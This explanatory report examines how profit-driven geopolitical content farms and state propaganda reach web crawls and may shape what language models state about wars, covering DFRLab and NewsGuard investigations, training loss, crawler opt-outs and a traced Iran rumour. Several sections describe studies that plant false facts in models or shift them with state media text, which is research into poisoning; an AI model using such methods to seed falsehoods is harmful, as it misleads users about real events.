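# How speculative geopolitical content-farm writing shapes what language models believe happened

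## What a geopolitical content farm is, and what it means for a model to believe something

A content farm is an operation that publishes large volumes of cheap material, with little or no checking, to earn advertising or platform revenue. Geopolitical content farms cover wars, coups and diplomatic crises, and their websites and video channels mix real events with rumour, forecasts and invention. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from very large collections of text, much of it from the open web, and many also look up web pages while they answer. Content-farm commentary can therefore reach a chatbot's user either because the model learned from it months or years earlier or because the model finds it while answering. It is hard to tell whether this happens often enough to change what models state about recent wars, partly because "content farm" and "believe"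 are loosely defined.

### Content farms and their neighbours

On 2 January 2026, a YouTube channel named Expert News posted a video falsely reporting that a Russian attack had fully destroyed the Ukrainian port in Mykolaiv. The case comes from DFRLab's *AI-generated YouTube channels co-opt war coverage to farm nearly two billion views* (2026), an investigation of twenty-six channels that publish machine-written scripts about current conflicts. DFRLab, which tracks online influence operations, saw advertisements on the videos but could not establish whether the channels' owners received any of the money. Even a case this clear therefore meets the definition of a content farm only if we assume, as seems fair, that the owners publish to make money.

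NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, avoids the problem by relying on what an outsider can see. NewsGuard (2026) counts a site as an "AI content farm" if AI produces a substantial part of its content, the site does not clearly disclose this, and an average reader would assume that people wrote it. By March 2026 the company had found 3,006 such sites. In *Tracking AI-enabled Misinformation*, NewsGuard's running list, Sadeghi, Dimitriadis and colleagues also require strong evidence that nobody exercises much oversight. They note that many of the sites depend for revenue on programmatic advertising, in which the ad industry's systems place adverts without regard to the quality of the page. The count is useful, but it does not quite measure commercial content farming. It leaves out farms staffed by human writers, which existed long before chatbots, and includes 358 sites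 that NewsGuard has linked to Storm-1516, a pro-Russian influence operation.

Storm-1516 is closer to state propaganda because its motive is political rather than financial. The same is true of Portal Kombat, a coordinated network of more than 190 websites spreading pro-Russian material across Europe, which the French agency VIGINUM exposed in February 2024. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper on a multilingual model, cites the network as a reason to filter Russian text with special care. A government can push one line for years whether or not it attracts an audience, but a content farm has to follow its audience's interests. Some of the channels that DFRLab studied focused on Armenia and Azerbaijan in the summer of 2025 and had switched to Ukraine and the United States by the following winter.

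Content farms and state propaganda overlap. EU DisinfoLab (2022) described "disinformation entrepreneurs" who ran pro-Kremlin YouTube channels from the start of the war in Ukraine and gained fame, and through it money, by being first with the news. According to NewsGuard, Russian state media also picked up a false story from a content farm called CitizenWatchReport, which claimed that two US senators had spent $814,000 on hotels in Ukraine.

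Partisan news can resemble content-farm writing. A partisan outlet selects and slants stories because its owners or readers want one side to win, and it may still employ reporters and print corrections. The two are hard to tell apart by appearance. *Paid actors, AI writing* (Tani, 2026) described a business operation in which "ghost creators" reach millions of viewers with nearly identical, sensationalised videos attacking the Democrats.

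Honest analysis that turns out wrong is different from content-farm writing. An analyst who wrote in February 2022 that Kyiv would fall within days made a bad forecast, but signed it and gave an argument, so readers could later check it against events. The difference lies in how the author worked, so a content farm that accurately summarizes peace talks is still a content farm. In training text, though, a wrong forecast and a content-farm article can look much alike, because both are confident prose about something that never happened.

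### Four kinds of statement

Plenty of war content makes no claims about events. Wilkins (2026), in *Facebook Is Letting Accounts Commit Stolen Valor Using AI Slop of Troops*, found an account with 113,000 followers posting videos of an AI-generated American soldier who asks viewers to remember him. A model could learn little that is false about the war from such videos. The relevant material makes statements about what happened, and these statements come in four kinds.

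A verified event is one confirmed by independent evidence, such as accounts from several reporters on the scene, imagery, or an admission by the side it harms. The joint US and Israeli strikes on Iran on 28 February 2026, the starting point of Brookings' *Generative AI as a weapon of war in Iran*, are an example. A reported claim is someone's statement that something happened, which has not yet been independently confirmed. If an army announces that it has taken a village and the defenders deny it, the capture is a reported claim, even though the announcement is a fact. Speculation or forecast is about what may happen or what may lie behind events. For example, some of the DFRLab videos suggested that a diplomatic break between Russia and Azerbaijan was imminent. A fabrication is an event that the publisher or its software made up, like the destruction of the port in Mykolaiv.

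One post can contain several of these. US forces captured the Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro in January 2026, which is a verified event. Sadeghi and colleagues report that a picture shared afterwards as Maduro with a bag over his head in fact shows Saddam Hussein in 2003. In the DFRLab network, real and invented events were presented in the same neutral tone and with the same production quality, so style does little to help a reader or a filter tell them apart. Removing "the ministry says" from a reported claim, or "could" from a forecast, also makes it read as an event.

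### How a model learns from text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the beginning of a text, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, consists of running the model over a huge collection of documents, called a corpus, and adjusting its internal numbers, the weights or parameters, so that the tokens which really do come next get a higher probability. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, write the quantity that this process reduces, the loss, as

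$$\mathcal{L}(\hat{p}) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}\left[-\log \hat{p}(x)\right]$$

Here *x* is a document from the training text, *p* is the distribution of that text, and 𝔼 means an average over documents. The model gives the whole document the probability *p̂*(*x*), which is the product of the probabilities it gives to each token in turn. For example, a document might contain the words "the attack left the port in ruins". The token "ruins" adds about 0.7 to the loss if the model gave it a probability of 0.5 after "in", and about 3.9 if the model gave it only 0.02. In the second case, training pushes the weights harder toward predicting "ruins" there.

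The formula has no term for the actual state of the port, so real events affect the loss only through what people or machines wrote about them. If four articles are identical up to the words "the port is", and three continue with "destroyed" and one with "intact", the loss on those articles is lowest when the model gives "destroyed" a probability of three quarters, whatever happened to the port.

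That indirect route can still favour the truth a little, because accurate accounts agree with each other while mistakes tend to differ. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small models from scratch on mathematical problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. He measured the correct solution's share of the probability against every wrong solution his error generator could produce. A model that only copied frequencies would score 50%. With random errors, a model of 86 million parameters scored 59%. When the errors all followed a single false rule, the score was 49%, which shows no preference for the truth, and models of up to three billion parameters did no better. Altered Wikipedia paragraphs, in which every "France" became "Japan" and every "Paris" became "Tokyo", gave a similar result.

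Models did favour the correct answer over one false rule of a different construction, so a consistent error does not always persist, and Krestnikov makes no claim about production models, which are far larger. The pattern is still a concern for war commentary. Rumours that contradict each other resemble his random errors, but an invented strike that a network repeats in near-identical videos, as the DFRLab channels did with much of their material, looks more like the single false rule.

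Kalai and colleagues list "garbage in, garbage out" as one cause of false output, since base models (models fresh from pretraining) may replicate the factual errors in their corpora. But they also prove that a model would make mistakes even if its training text had no errors. For arbitrary facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, the expected error rate is at least the share of facts that appear only once in the training data. If a fifth of the birthdays appear only once, the base model should be expected to get at least a fifth of them wrong. The date of a minor battle is probably this kind of fact, so a wrong answer about one doesn't prove that a content farm supplied it.

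After pretraining, developers use post-training to turn the model into an assistant. This also reduces some of the errors it copied, including common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. Those falsehoods are well known and widely rebutted. It is much less clear that post-training helps with an obscure false report, such as one about a strike on a port, that hardly anyone has debunked.

### Trained in or looked up

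*The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) points out that models now retrieve from the open web as well as learn from it. Retrieval means fetching web pages when a question is asked and adding them to the model's input. A trained-in belief is a claim that the model treats as true across varied questions when it is given no outside text.

A retrieved page and a trained-in belief can lead a model to give the same answer, but they need different fixes. If someone corrects the page, the model's next answer can change the same day, but a trained-in belief stays in the weights until the developer trains the model again. Every model also has a knowledge cutoff, a date after which its training text contains little or nothing, so for a war that began last month it has to rely on the pages it finds, or guess.

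A retrieved page also comes with an address that the model can pass on. Models mostly can't do this with text they were trained on. Brandon Stewart, a sociologist who studies how state media reach training data, says in Princeton SPIA's *The Impact of Government-Controlled Media on LLMs* (2026) that "Large language models separate the message from the messenger." In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) put false facts in the prompt of an ordinary eight-billion-parameter model. On simple questions, only 9% of its answers used the false fact as though it were the model's own knowledge; when the model went along with a false fact, it almost always named the prompt as the source. The experiment shows why an answer read off a page should not count as a belief, although a labelled fact in a prompt is not a news page and a larger model may behave differently.

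### What "believe" means here

Some philosophers would object to the word "belief". *Are language models rational?* (2024) argues that truth is the standard of correctness for belief, so a false belief is defective as a belief, and that many internal representations are not beliefs at all. Training a model on a loss that makes no reference to truth gives this objection some support. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) takes a rival view from Goldstein and Lederman, that a system has beliefs if treating it as a rational holder of those beliefs predicts its actions well enough. The paper tests this with medical screening, the party game Werewolf and forecasts of social science experiments. The probabilities that models stated in words were fairly good measures of belief, especially in the most capable models.

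Sutradhar and Roger say a model believes a fact if it behaves as if it does. The behaviour has to go beyond a single answer. This definition fits the concerns of somebody asking a chatbot about a war, for whom the model's behaviour is what matters.

A model's belief should survive rewording. A model that believes the Mykolaiv story will give compatible answers to "what happened to the port in January 2026?" and "can ships load there?" *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) adopts a similar definition from philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, which requires the model to consistently answer direct questions with the claim or with text that agrees with it. This is harder than it sounds, because small changes of phrasing can flip a model's judgment. *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2025) reviews this problem and notes that the field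 still lacks agreed criteria for belief.

The model should also use the claim in further reasoning. If asked to estimate Ukraine's export capacity, it would leave out the port of Mykolaiv even though the question didn't mention it. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) ran tests like this in *Believe It or Not*. They trained a model on the false claim that bakers bake cakes at 450°F, then asked it to write code for a smart oven and to estimate a bakery's maintenance budget.

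The model should also keep asserting the claim when challenged. Slocum and colleagues had a second model argue against the planted fact over four turns of conversation. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) pairs claims that a model rates as equally probable and puts both through the same series of challenges, to see whether the model abandons one sooner. Models often hold on to facts from training documents in such tests, but they tend to abandon facts that appear only in a prompt.

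Slocum and colleagues also test whether the model internally represents the planted claim as it represents true ones, which provides good supporting evidence where researchers have access to the weights. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use as standards for belief. Accuracy cannot help decide whether a model believes a particular falsehood, but coherence and use are close to the behaviour described above. Belief is a matter of degree under any of these standards. If a model repeats a claim under every wording but abandons it at the first objection, it is fair to call the belief shallow.

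### From page to answer

For a content farm's story to end up as a model's statement of fact, several things have to happen in order.

1. Somebody produces it. If it is a video, a model that learns only from text can pick it up only through a transcript, a description or a written copy.
2. A web crawl, which is an automated copy of many web pages, captures the text. Common Crawl is the largest public one.
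3. The text gets through the filters with which developers thin out a crawl before training.
4. The model learns it, meaning that training on the text changes the weights enough to affect later answers.
5. When a question comes, the model recalls the claim from its weights, or a search tool retrieves a page that carries it.
6. The model states the claim, perhaps with a source or a word of doubt, perhaps flatly.

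A page that a model retrieves through search doesn't have to pass training filters or be learned, but it does have to rank highly in the search engine. A page that reaches the model through training has to get through several steps, and success at one is little evidence of success at the next. A billion views on YouTube is evidence only about the first step. A crawled page may never reach a training corpus, and even if it does, the model may not learn anything usable from it.

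### What researchers have tested

Few studies directly follow profit-driven war commentary along this path. DFRLab's investigation and NewsGuard's count cover publishers and their reach. Experiments that train models on selected text and measure the result have mostly used other kinds of text, so this report relies on studies of similar material.

State-coordinated media, meaning news text that a government scripts, directs or controls, has received the most attention. For *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (*Nature*, 2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues gave an open model additional training on Chinese state-coordinated news. With as few as 6,400 documents, the retrained model gave the more pro-government answer nearly 80% of the time when compared with the original on prompts in Chinese. This is good evidence that a modest amount of real published text can change a model's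 answers. But the study measured favourability towards a government, which is different from whether a model believes a port is still standing. State media also repeat official phrasing more consistently than a content farm chasing clicks has reason to. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* extracted 118 million state media articles from a public web corpus and found that they make up as much as 17.8% of the Uyghur text. Nobody appears to have made a comparable count for war content farms.

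Experiments with planted facts come closer in subject matter. Slocum and colleagues used the false claim that Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025, among others, and a geopolitical content farm could publish the same story. But the researchers trained the model on 40,000 generated documents about each fact, mixed with only an equal number of ordinary web pages, and few rumours about a war could make up close to half of a model's training data.

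## How pay-per-view war commentary is made

The amount of false war commentary that can reach a training corpus depends partly on how much it costs to make, and on whether its makers produce many different stories or many copies of one. Few owners explain how they work, so most of what outsiders know comes from investigators who watched the channels and websites. An operator usually picks a conflict, finds a story about it, rewrites the story, adds a dramatic headline, copies the result across several outlets, and then tries to earn money from the views.

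### From a war to a video

The operator needs a war that people are already following. Rafael González, a Spanish specialist in the social effects of AI, explains in Maldita.es' *A network of 15 YouTube channels with over 200 deepfakes* (2026) that commentary on conflicts and threats gets immediate attention and a lot of interaction. The twenty-six channels that DFRLab investigated seem to have tried different conflicts to find the one that worked best. They switched from Armenia and Azerbaijan to Ukraine, and some then moved on to unrest in Iran and its tensions with the United States. The timing of the channels' changes is better evidence of a plan than the turn to Iran, which an ordinary newsroom would also have made that winter. The channels changed subject together, and eight of them stopped posting at the same time and later resumed together.

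The channels mixed summaries of real news with invented events, such as the Mykolaiv story and strikes on military infrastructure in Rzeszów, Poland. DFRLab calls this mixture a tactic that uses the trust viewers build up while watching accurate reports. It could also be partly accidental, because a language model asked to stretch two lines about an attack into a long script may well invent details of the destruction. Nobody outside the operation can tell whether the mixing was deliberate or accidental.

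A language model almost certainly did some of the writing, because the video descriptions on at least one channel still contained a chatbot's remarks to its user, including suggestions for further edits. Whoever posted them had probably not read them through. Synthetic voices narrate most of the videos, and five channels have AI-generated presenters behind news desks. None of this takes much skill. DFRLab's *AI-generated news channels spread election fraud and separatist narratives in Canada* (2025) mentions commercial services that generate the parts of a video, including the script. Maldita.es, a Spanish fact-checking organisation, asked one such service, HeyGen, for a video of the political scientist John Mearsheimer discussing Ukraine in Spanish, a language he says he barely speaks. HeyGen already had his likeness in its gallery, under the name David, and produced the video in a few minutes.

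Video titles often make stronger claims than the scripts. The fifteen channels that Maldita.es found had published more than 200 fake Mearsheimer videos. In the title of one, from 31 January 2026, a channel announced explosions at an Iranian nuclear site and the collapse of the regime. In another title, a channel claimed that Vice President JD Vance was exposing Donald Trump over chaos at the US immigration agency, but the video was about the Epstein case and mentioned neither Vance nor the agency. This matters for training because a crawler can copy the title from the web page, while the milder script may exist only as audio.

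Then the operator reuses the video. DFRLab found that some videos on a channel called "Word Power 360" (in Russian) still carried the branding of another, "Top Stories Now". Graphika, a company that studies online networks, found similar reuse on a larger scale. Its report *Pundit by Prompt* (Sadek and Turner, 2026) describes more than 300 accounts and channels on which AI-generated experts or deepfakes of real ones comment on world affairs. One invented expert appeared on 154 channels. Sadek and Turner thought the accounts probably shared tools for making content, but could not confirm that they belonged to one network. They also found much of the commentary factual and unbiased, although hostility to the West recurred.

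This method also suits subjects other than war. In *AI “news” channels are flooding YouTube with blue-state doom*, Stan (2026) describes channels that invent economic collapse in states run by Democrats. Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, counted over 1.7 billion views on 24 channels devoted mainly to AI-generated legal and police stories.

### How big the YouTube network is

The DFRLab channels publish in English and Russian. By March 2026 they had 1,965,892 subscribers and more than 1.8 billion lifetime views, but these totals don't mean that invented war news had an enormous audience.

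One channel accounts for over a billion of the views, while the smallest has thirteen subscribers. Some channels are older than the operation, with the oldest dating from 2007, and DFRLab suspects that someone turned these into content farms in 2025. If so, their lifetime totals include views of their earlier videos. The war videos therefore account for an unknown share of the 1.8 billion views, and the videos about invented events account for a smaller share.

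The network has been hard to get rid of. Twenty-three of its twenty-six channels were still active on 23 March 2026. A few disappeared during the research, but new ones with the same features appeared.

The videos carry advertisements, but their owners may not earn anything from them. DFRLab could not determine whether the channels belonged to the YouTube Partner Program, through which YouTube shares advertising revenue with creators. The fake Mearsheimer channels were earning nothing from YouTube as of 11 February 2026, and González thinks their owners were building them up to use later. Channels with an audience can be sold. Fortune (2025) profiled a man named Davis who has built and sold AI-driven channels with roughly 400,000 to a million subscribers. Some owners of the Mearsheimer channels kept their audience but switched to different content. The address of the video about the collapse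 of Iran's regime now leads to a video of several men in a field in Pakistan, which still shows the old view count.

### What an item costs and earns

Suppose an item costs *c* dollars to make and brings in *r* dollars per thousand views. It pays for itself once it reaches

$$V^{*} = 1000 \times \frac{c}{r}$$

views. Nobody has published either number for the war channels, so the following figures are only illustrative. If a machine-written and machine-narrated video costs $1 and earns $2 per thousand views, it breaks even at 500 views. If a person writes and narrates it for $50, it needs 25,000.

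Most videos get few views, which makes the difference in cost more important. If an owner posts 100 videos, and one gets 100,000 views while the other 99 get 100 each, the batch gets 109,900 views and earns about $220. The batch costs $100 to make with the machine, leaving a profit of $120, but $5,000 with the human writer. Paying someone $20 to check each machine-written script would raise the cost from $100 to $2,100, and the videos would need nearly ten times as many views to cover it. On numbers like these, an owner who checks the facts goes out of business unless accuracy attracts a much larger audience.

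Published earnings estimates don't establish the real value of *r*, and none of those below is specific to war videos. According to Fortune, the video-editing company Kapwing found that channels posting only low-quality AI content had collected over 63 billion views and earned an estimated $117 million a year. Dividing the revenue by the views wouldn't give a valid rate, because the views are a lifetime total and the revenue is annual. The revenue is also modelled. Net Influencer reports that Kapwing used an average rate per thousand views to estimate that the most-viewed channel, which posts videos of an AI-generated monkey, earns $4.25 million a year. The Decoder reports that Kapwing's ten highest earners make an estimated $33.6 million a year between them, so a few channels probably earn a large share of the money.

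Small sums also go further where wages are low. The journalist Max Read, cited by The Decoder, says most producers of this material live in middle-income countries such as India, Kenya and Vietnam, where YouTube might pay more than a typical wage. The Mearsheimer network appears to operate from Pakistan.

### The websites

Content-farm websites make money the same way, but from programmatic advertising instead of YouTube's. In October 2025 a site called News 24 falsely reported that Coca-Cola, which does not sponsor the Super Bowl, had threatened to cancel its sponsorship. NewsGuard found advertisements for Expedia, AT&T and other large companies beside the story.

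NewsGuard finds such sites with software from Pangram Labs that detects machine-written text, and its analysts then review the results and remove false positives. By March 2026 it had identified 3,006 sites, more than double the number a year earlier, and was adding 300 to 500 a month. Some of the growth may come from better detection, since NewsGuard was introducing the software at the same time.

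Sadeghi and colleagues found the sites in sixteen languages and note that they tend to publish dozens of articles a day. At 24 articles a day each, 3,006 sites would produce roughly 26 million a year. That total includes articles about celebrities, health and consumer brands as well as wars, and nobody has counted the war articles separately.

NewsGuard also has a commercial interest in the subject. It sells its ratings and its list of content farms to advertisers, who use them to avoid advertising on those sites. It also offers its data to AI companies, whose chatbots it tests. This is no reason to think the count is wrong, but outsiders can't check it without asking the company for the full list.

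### Paid posts in the Iran war

The clearest evidence of people making money from false war reports comes from X, which pays some users based on how much attention their posts get. After the United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026, BBC Verify, the BBC's fact-checking team, found AI-generated videos and satellite images of the war that together had hundreds of millions of views. One fake video of missiles hitting Tel Aviv appeared in more than 300 posts.

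Timothy Graham, a digital media researcher at Queensland University of Technology, estimated for BBC Verify that X pays about $8 to $12 per million impressions from verified users. To qualify, a user needs a premium subscription and five million impressions within three months. Graham called viral AI content "basically a money printer", but at about one cent per thousand impressions, an item that costs $1 to make needs around 100,000 impressions from verified users to pay for itself. The business suits people who repost other people's clips at almost no cost or who run many accounts. X's head of product, Nikita Bier, said the company had caught a man in Pakistan who had hacked 31 accounts and renamed them "Iran War Monitor" or something similar the day before the war began.

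Bier also said that 99% of the accounts spreading such videos were trying to "game monetization". X has not published how many accounts it pays or how much they earn, so nobody outside the company can check this. Other motives also played a part. The Tehran Times, a newspaper linked to the Iranian state, shared a fabricated satellite image of heavy damage to the US naval headquarters in Bahrain. Iran had struck the base, but the image exaggerated the damage.

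X responded by announcing that it would temporarily stop paying creators who post AI-generated videos of armed conflict without a label. The rule does not cover written rumours, which are the easiest material for a language model to learn from.

### How one rumour lost its "reportedly"

One written rumour was that Ayatollah Alireza Arafi had been killed. On 1 March, after the strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, Iran announced that Arafi would sit on a three-member interim council. Commentators on X began predicting Arafi's death that same day. Early on 2 March, an account called Crypto Rover posted that he "has reportedly been killed in an airstrike". Pubity, another large account, used the same seven words. NewsX reproduced both posts.

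The commentator Melissa Francis also posted the claim on 2 March, but without "reportedly". Under the word "BREAKING", Francis wrote that Arafi "has been killed in an airstrike" after 22 hours on the job. The exact number makes the post look better informed than the cautious ones. The dates don't show whether Francis was copying Crypto Rover or somebody else.

*Next Guy Up Already Down?* (Welborn, 2026), an article on the American site Hot Air, put Francis's post at the top. The first half of the headline is a question, but the second half states that Khamenei's successor lasted 22 hours. The article begins "Nothing confirmed yet". Further down, after quoting a prediction that Arafi would not last long, Welborn adds "Seems so." A reader can work out that the story is doubtful, but a training process that splits the page into pieces might keep the headline and lose the warning.

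Newspapers were more careful about the death. Deccan Chronicle's *Reports Claim Iran's Interim Leader Arafi Killed in Airstrike* (2026) noted that neither Iranian state media nor the major news agencies had confirmed it. Etemaad Daily ran almost exactly the same text. Nair's *US–Iran–Israel War* (2026), which opens with the same words as a passage Welborn quoted, also called the claim unverified. But the Deccan Chronicle article also stated as fact that Iran had selected Arafi as Supreme Leader, when he was only a member of the council, and the careful copies repeated this error.

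By 3 March the rumour of Arafi's death had led to commentary. IBTimes UK's *Is Ayatollah Arafa Confirmed Dead?* (2026) is a long article built on a claim by Michael Flynn, a former US national security adviser, and offers no new evidence that Arafi was dead. It speculates that mourning rallies could turn into recruitment drives and treats Tehran's supposed silence as significant. Iranian media had in fact carried a speech by Arafi on 2 March, according to DUBAWA's *False! Iran’s Arafi not dead and he is not new Supreme leader* (2026), a fact-check from West Africa. DUBAWA also dropped the hedge in Crypto Rover's post, summarising it as a claim that Arafi "is dead".

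Crypto Rover's post had 1.6 million views by 3 March. At Graham's rate, those views would be worth at most $19, and there is no evidence that X paid the account anything. None of these outlets has been shown to be a content farm, so the case shows how a war rumour spreads through ordinary commercial media and social accounts. In this small set of copies, the news articles mostly kept the hedge, while a short post written for effect dropped it.

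Cautious wording can also make a rumour more believable. Tuquero (2026), in *A narrative that Netanyahu died spread widely on social media*, traced the false story that Israel's prime minister had died in March 2026. One post that stated "Netanyahu is dead" drew 8.3 million views. Its evidence was a clip of the US Treasury secretary leaving an interview to see the president. Another account shared a fake notice from Netanyahu's office that called the rumours "UNCONFIRMED" and promised efforts to contact him. A filter that scored text for cautious language would have rated this notice above many true reports.

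Established news organisations also publish false reports of this kind. On 8 May 2025, during the fighting between India and Pakistan, Indian television channels falsely announced that Karachi's port had been destroyed and that Islamabad had fallen, according to Global Voices (2025). The Washington Post traced another rumour from that night, of a coup in Pakistan, to a WhatsApp message from India's public broadcaster, which denies sending one, according to Storyboard18. Removing every content farm from a corpus would leave stories like these in place.

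### From soundtrack to training text

Developers have used transcripts of other YouTube videos as training text. The Pile, an open training corpus that the research group EleutherAI released in 2020, includes YouTube subtitles, but only those written by people, which an automated channel may not have. The New York Times reported in 2024 that OpenAI had transcribed more than a million hours of YouTube videos and used the text to train GPT-4.

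Both cases are older than the war videos of 2025 and 2026, so they show that video scripts can end up in training data, but not that these scripts have. DFRLab did not look for the scripts in any training data, and the largest developers do not publish their training corpora. Titles, video descriptions and articles on content-farm websites can enter a corpus in fewer steps because they are already text.

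## How these pages enter web crawls while reputable news opts out

A content farm's article can reach a model through training only if a crawler finds its address, fetches the page and stores readable text. Since 2023, many reputable news publishers have told AI crawlers not to collect their pages, while most sites that publish false news have not. Some researchers worry that training data will therefore contain less good reporting and a larger share of false news. The worry is reasonable, but developers also get news through paid licences, copies on other sites, and crawlers that ignore the publishers' instructions.

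### How a crawler finds and stores a page

Common Crawl is a non-profit that releases a free crawl of more than two billion web pages about once a month. According to a Mozilla Foundation study cited on Common Crawl's *About* page, at least 64% of 47 language models published between 2019 and 2023 were trained on filtered versions of its data. Large developers also run their own crawlers.

Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot, visits addresses collected from news feeds, links on other pages, and sitemaps, which are files listing a site's own pages. In 2018 and 2019, Common Crawl took new addresses from the feeds and sitemaps of sites in the 60 million highest-ranking domains, so a site's rank affected whether CCBot picked up its new articles.

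The ranking relies partly on harmonic centrality, which measures how few links separate a site from the rest of the web:

$$H(x) = \sum_{y \neq x} \frac{1}{d(y,x)}$$

Here *d*(*y*, *x*) is the smallest number of links that lead from site *y* to site *x*. A site that links directly to *x* adds 1 to its score, a site two links away adds a half, and a site with no route to *x* adds nothing. If 190 sites all link to each other and no other site links to them, each scores 189. But if ten million sites can reach a popular site within three links, and that site links to a content farm, all ten million can reach the farm within four. That gives the farm a score of at least 2.5 million. A farm with no incoming links should rank low, but a single link from a well-connected site could raise its rank.

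Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot, reads a site's robots.txt file before fetching pages. An owner who wants to keep it out adds two lines to the file, one naming CCBot and one disallowing the whole site. Common Crawl promises in its *Frequently Asked Questions* that CCBot will then stop crawling the site. Without a robots.txt file, crawlers may assume that everything is open. Crawlers can also ignore the file's rules. Mehri, Ebadi and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* that, under the technical standard for robots.txt, these rules "are not a form of access authorization".

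Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot, downloads the raw HTML that a server first sends. It does not run the JavaScript that many modern sites use to fill in their text after a browser opens the page. Common Crawl keeps the raw download and extracts plain text from it. It samples only part of each site, so it can miss an article even on a site that is fully open to crawlers.

### Propaganda sites in Common Crawl

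*Pravda in the pipeline*, an April 2026 audit by DFRLab, found that Common Crawl's whole archive held 37 articles from the Pravda network's English-language site in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later. The network is a pro-Russian operation that VIGINUM had exposed as Portal Kombat. The audit covers state-aligned propaganda, not content farms, but both kinds of site enter the archive through the same crawler.

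The Pravda network's robots.txt file and sitemap lead crawlers straight to its articles. DFRLab thinks that CCBot also began to treat the site as more valuable in late 2024. Content farms probably lead crawlers to their articles in the same way, because search engines use sitemaps and search brings visitors who see the adverts.

Forty thousand pages would still be only one in 50,000 of a single two-billion-page crawl, and these come from many crawls. The site has also grown much faster than the archived part of it. DFRLab nevertheless expects the pages to skew future models' answers on subjects that matter to Russian foreign policy, especially in languages with less training text. That could happen on an obscure question with little other coverage, but a count of archived pages can't establish it.

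DFRLab also looked for signs that a model had trained on such material. It gave Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base the opening sentence of a known article and checked whether the model continued with the rest. This test works better on a base model than on a chatbot, because a chatbot's later training hides much of what it memorised. Llama's knowledge cutoff is December 2023, before most of the Pravda articles existed, so DFRLab had to test other material.

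One test used a January 2023 article from RT, the Russian state broadcaster, that repeated a false Kremlin story about US-Ukrainian biological laboratories. Common Crawl had archived the article at least 17 times in 2023. Given the first sentence, Llama completed the article almost word for word. A model can't guess a whole article, so this is strong evidence that Meta trained Llama on the text. However, the training copy may have come from another site, and the test doesn't show that Llama would assert the article's claims when someone asks about Ukraine.

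The same method failed on Reliable Russian News, a site run by the Russian operation Doppelgänger, although Common Crawl had archived nearly 10,000 of its pages by the end of 2023. DFRLab concludes that being archived doesn't guarantee that a page ends up in a model, which is true because Meta removes duplicates and filters and scores its data before training. But the failed test is weaker evidence than the successful one, because models mostly memorise text that appears many times. Llama may have been trained on these pages without being able to reproduce them.

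The Chinese case shows that whether a crawl captures an article can depend on how the page is built. Glassbridge is a network of public relations firms that distributes Chinese state media under other names. Its pages load their text with JavaScript, so the copies that DFRLab checked in Common Crawl contained no article text, and Llama could not complete any Glassbridge articles. The same domains also carry paid press releases as ordinary HTML. Llama reproduced one release almost exactly, a notice from the Chinese broadcaster CGTN about a documentary on the Iraq War, and recalled a company's phone number and web address from another. The model may have learned the CGTN notice from PR Newswire, which DFRLab credits for its picture of the notice.

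The choice of model limits all these results. DFRLab picked Llama because few base models of that size are public. In April 2026, it judged the model roughly two generations behind the frontier. The audit therefore shows that some state propaganda got into one large model's training data by the end of 2023. Developers of newer models may filter better, or they may have many more such pages to filter out.

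### Who bars the crawlers

Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao (2026), in *Is Misinformation More Open?*, compared how reputable and misinformation sites treat 63 AI crawlers and related bots. They classified the sites using Media Bias/Fact Check, whose reviewers rate news sites by hand. The 710 misinformation sites had low ratings for credibility and factual reporting and a label such as "Questionable Source". The 3,369 reputable sites had high ratings on both and no strong political lean.

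| Share of sites that | Reputable | Misinformation |
|---|---|---|
| bar at least one AI crawler in robots.txt | 60.0% | 9.1% |
| bar CCBot in robots.txt | 48.3% | 3.1% |
| refuse requests labelled ClaudeBot | 24.8% | 25.6% |
| refuse requests labelled Anthropic-AI | 18.0% | 10.2% |
| refuse both of these | 16.9% | 9.8% |

The first row covers only sites that have a robots.txt file. More than a quarter of the misinformation sites have none, which leaves them open to crawlers by default. Among all working sites, the shares are about 58% and 7%. The second row matters most for models trained on Common Crawl, and its relative gap is even wider.

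The reputable sites reacted quickly. In September 2023, a month after OpenAI announced its training crawler, GPTBot, 23% of them blocked at least one AI crawler. That share rose to 50% by January 2024 and nearly 60% by May 2025. Among the misinformation sites, it rose from 4.6% to 9.2% over the whole period. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues considered whether reputable sites block more only because they are more popular and have more staff to manage crawlers. Popularity doesn't seem to explain the whole difference, since ten of the fourteen misinformation sites that the researchers could reach among the 10,000 most visited domains placed no limits on AI crawlers.

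The last three rows of the table come from a different test. The researchers requested each site's homepage under a neutral name and then under two names associated with Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, to see whether the server would refuse. The gap between misinformation sites and reputable ones was smaller in this test, and for ClaudeBot it disappeared, even though under 3% of misinformation sites bar ClaudeBot in robots.txt. Their owners may have bought a firewall or hosting service that blocks bots without thinking about AI training. A robots.txt file can therefore make a site look more open than it is. The researchers did not test CCBot's name, so it is unclear whether the same holds for Common Crawl.

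Leaving a site open to AI crawlers is also normal. Mehri and colleagues read the robots.txt files of 569 startups in October 2026 and found that only 3.2% barred any AI training crawler, while 82.1% mentioned no AI crawler at all. The misinformation sites are about as open as these startups, so we needn't assume their owners want to influence AI models. News publishers are unusual in blocking crawlers, which they do because they have articles to sell.

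This may not describe content farms well. Media Bias/Fact Check reviews sites one at a time and mostly in English, and the 710 sites can't include most of the 3,006 AI content farms NewsGuard has found. A farm's owner has little to gain from blocking crawlers, since the articles cost almost nothing to produce and nobody would pay to license them. So I would be surprised if farms were less open to crawlers than the sites in the study, but nobody has checked.

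### What opt-outs did to state media in a training corpus

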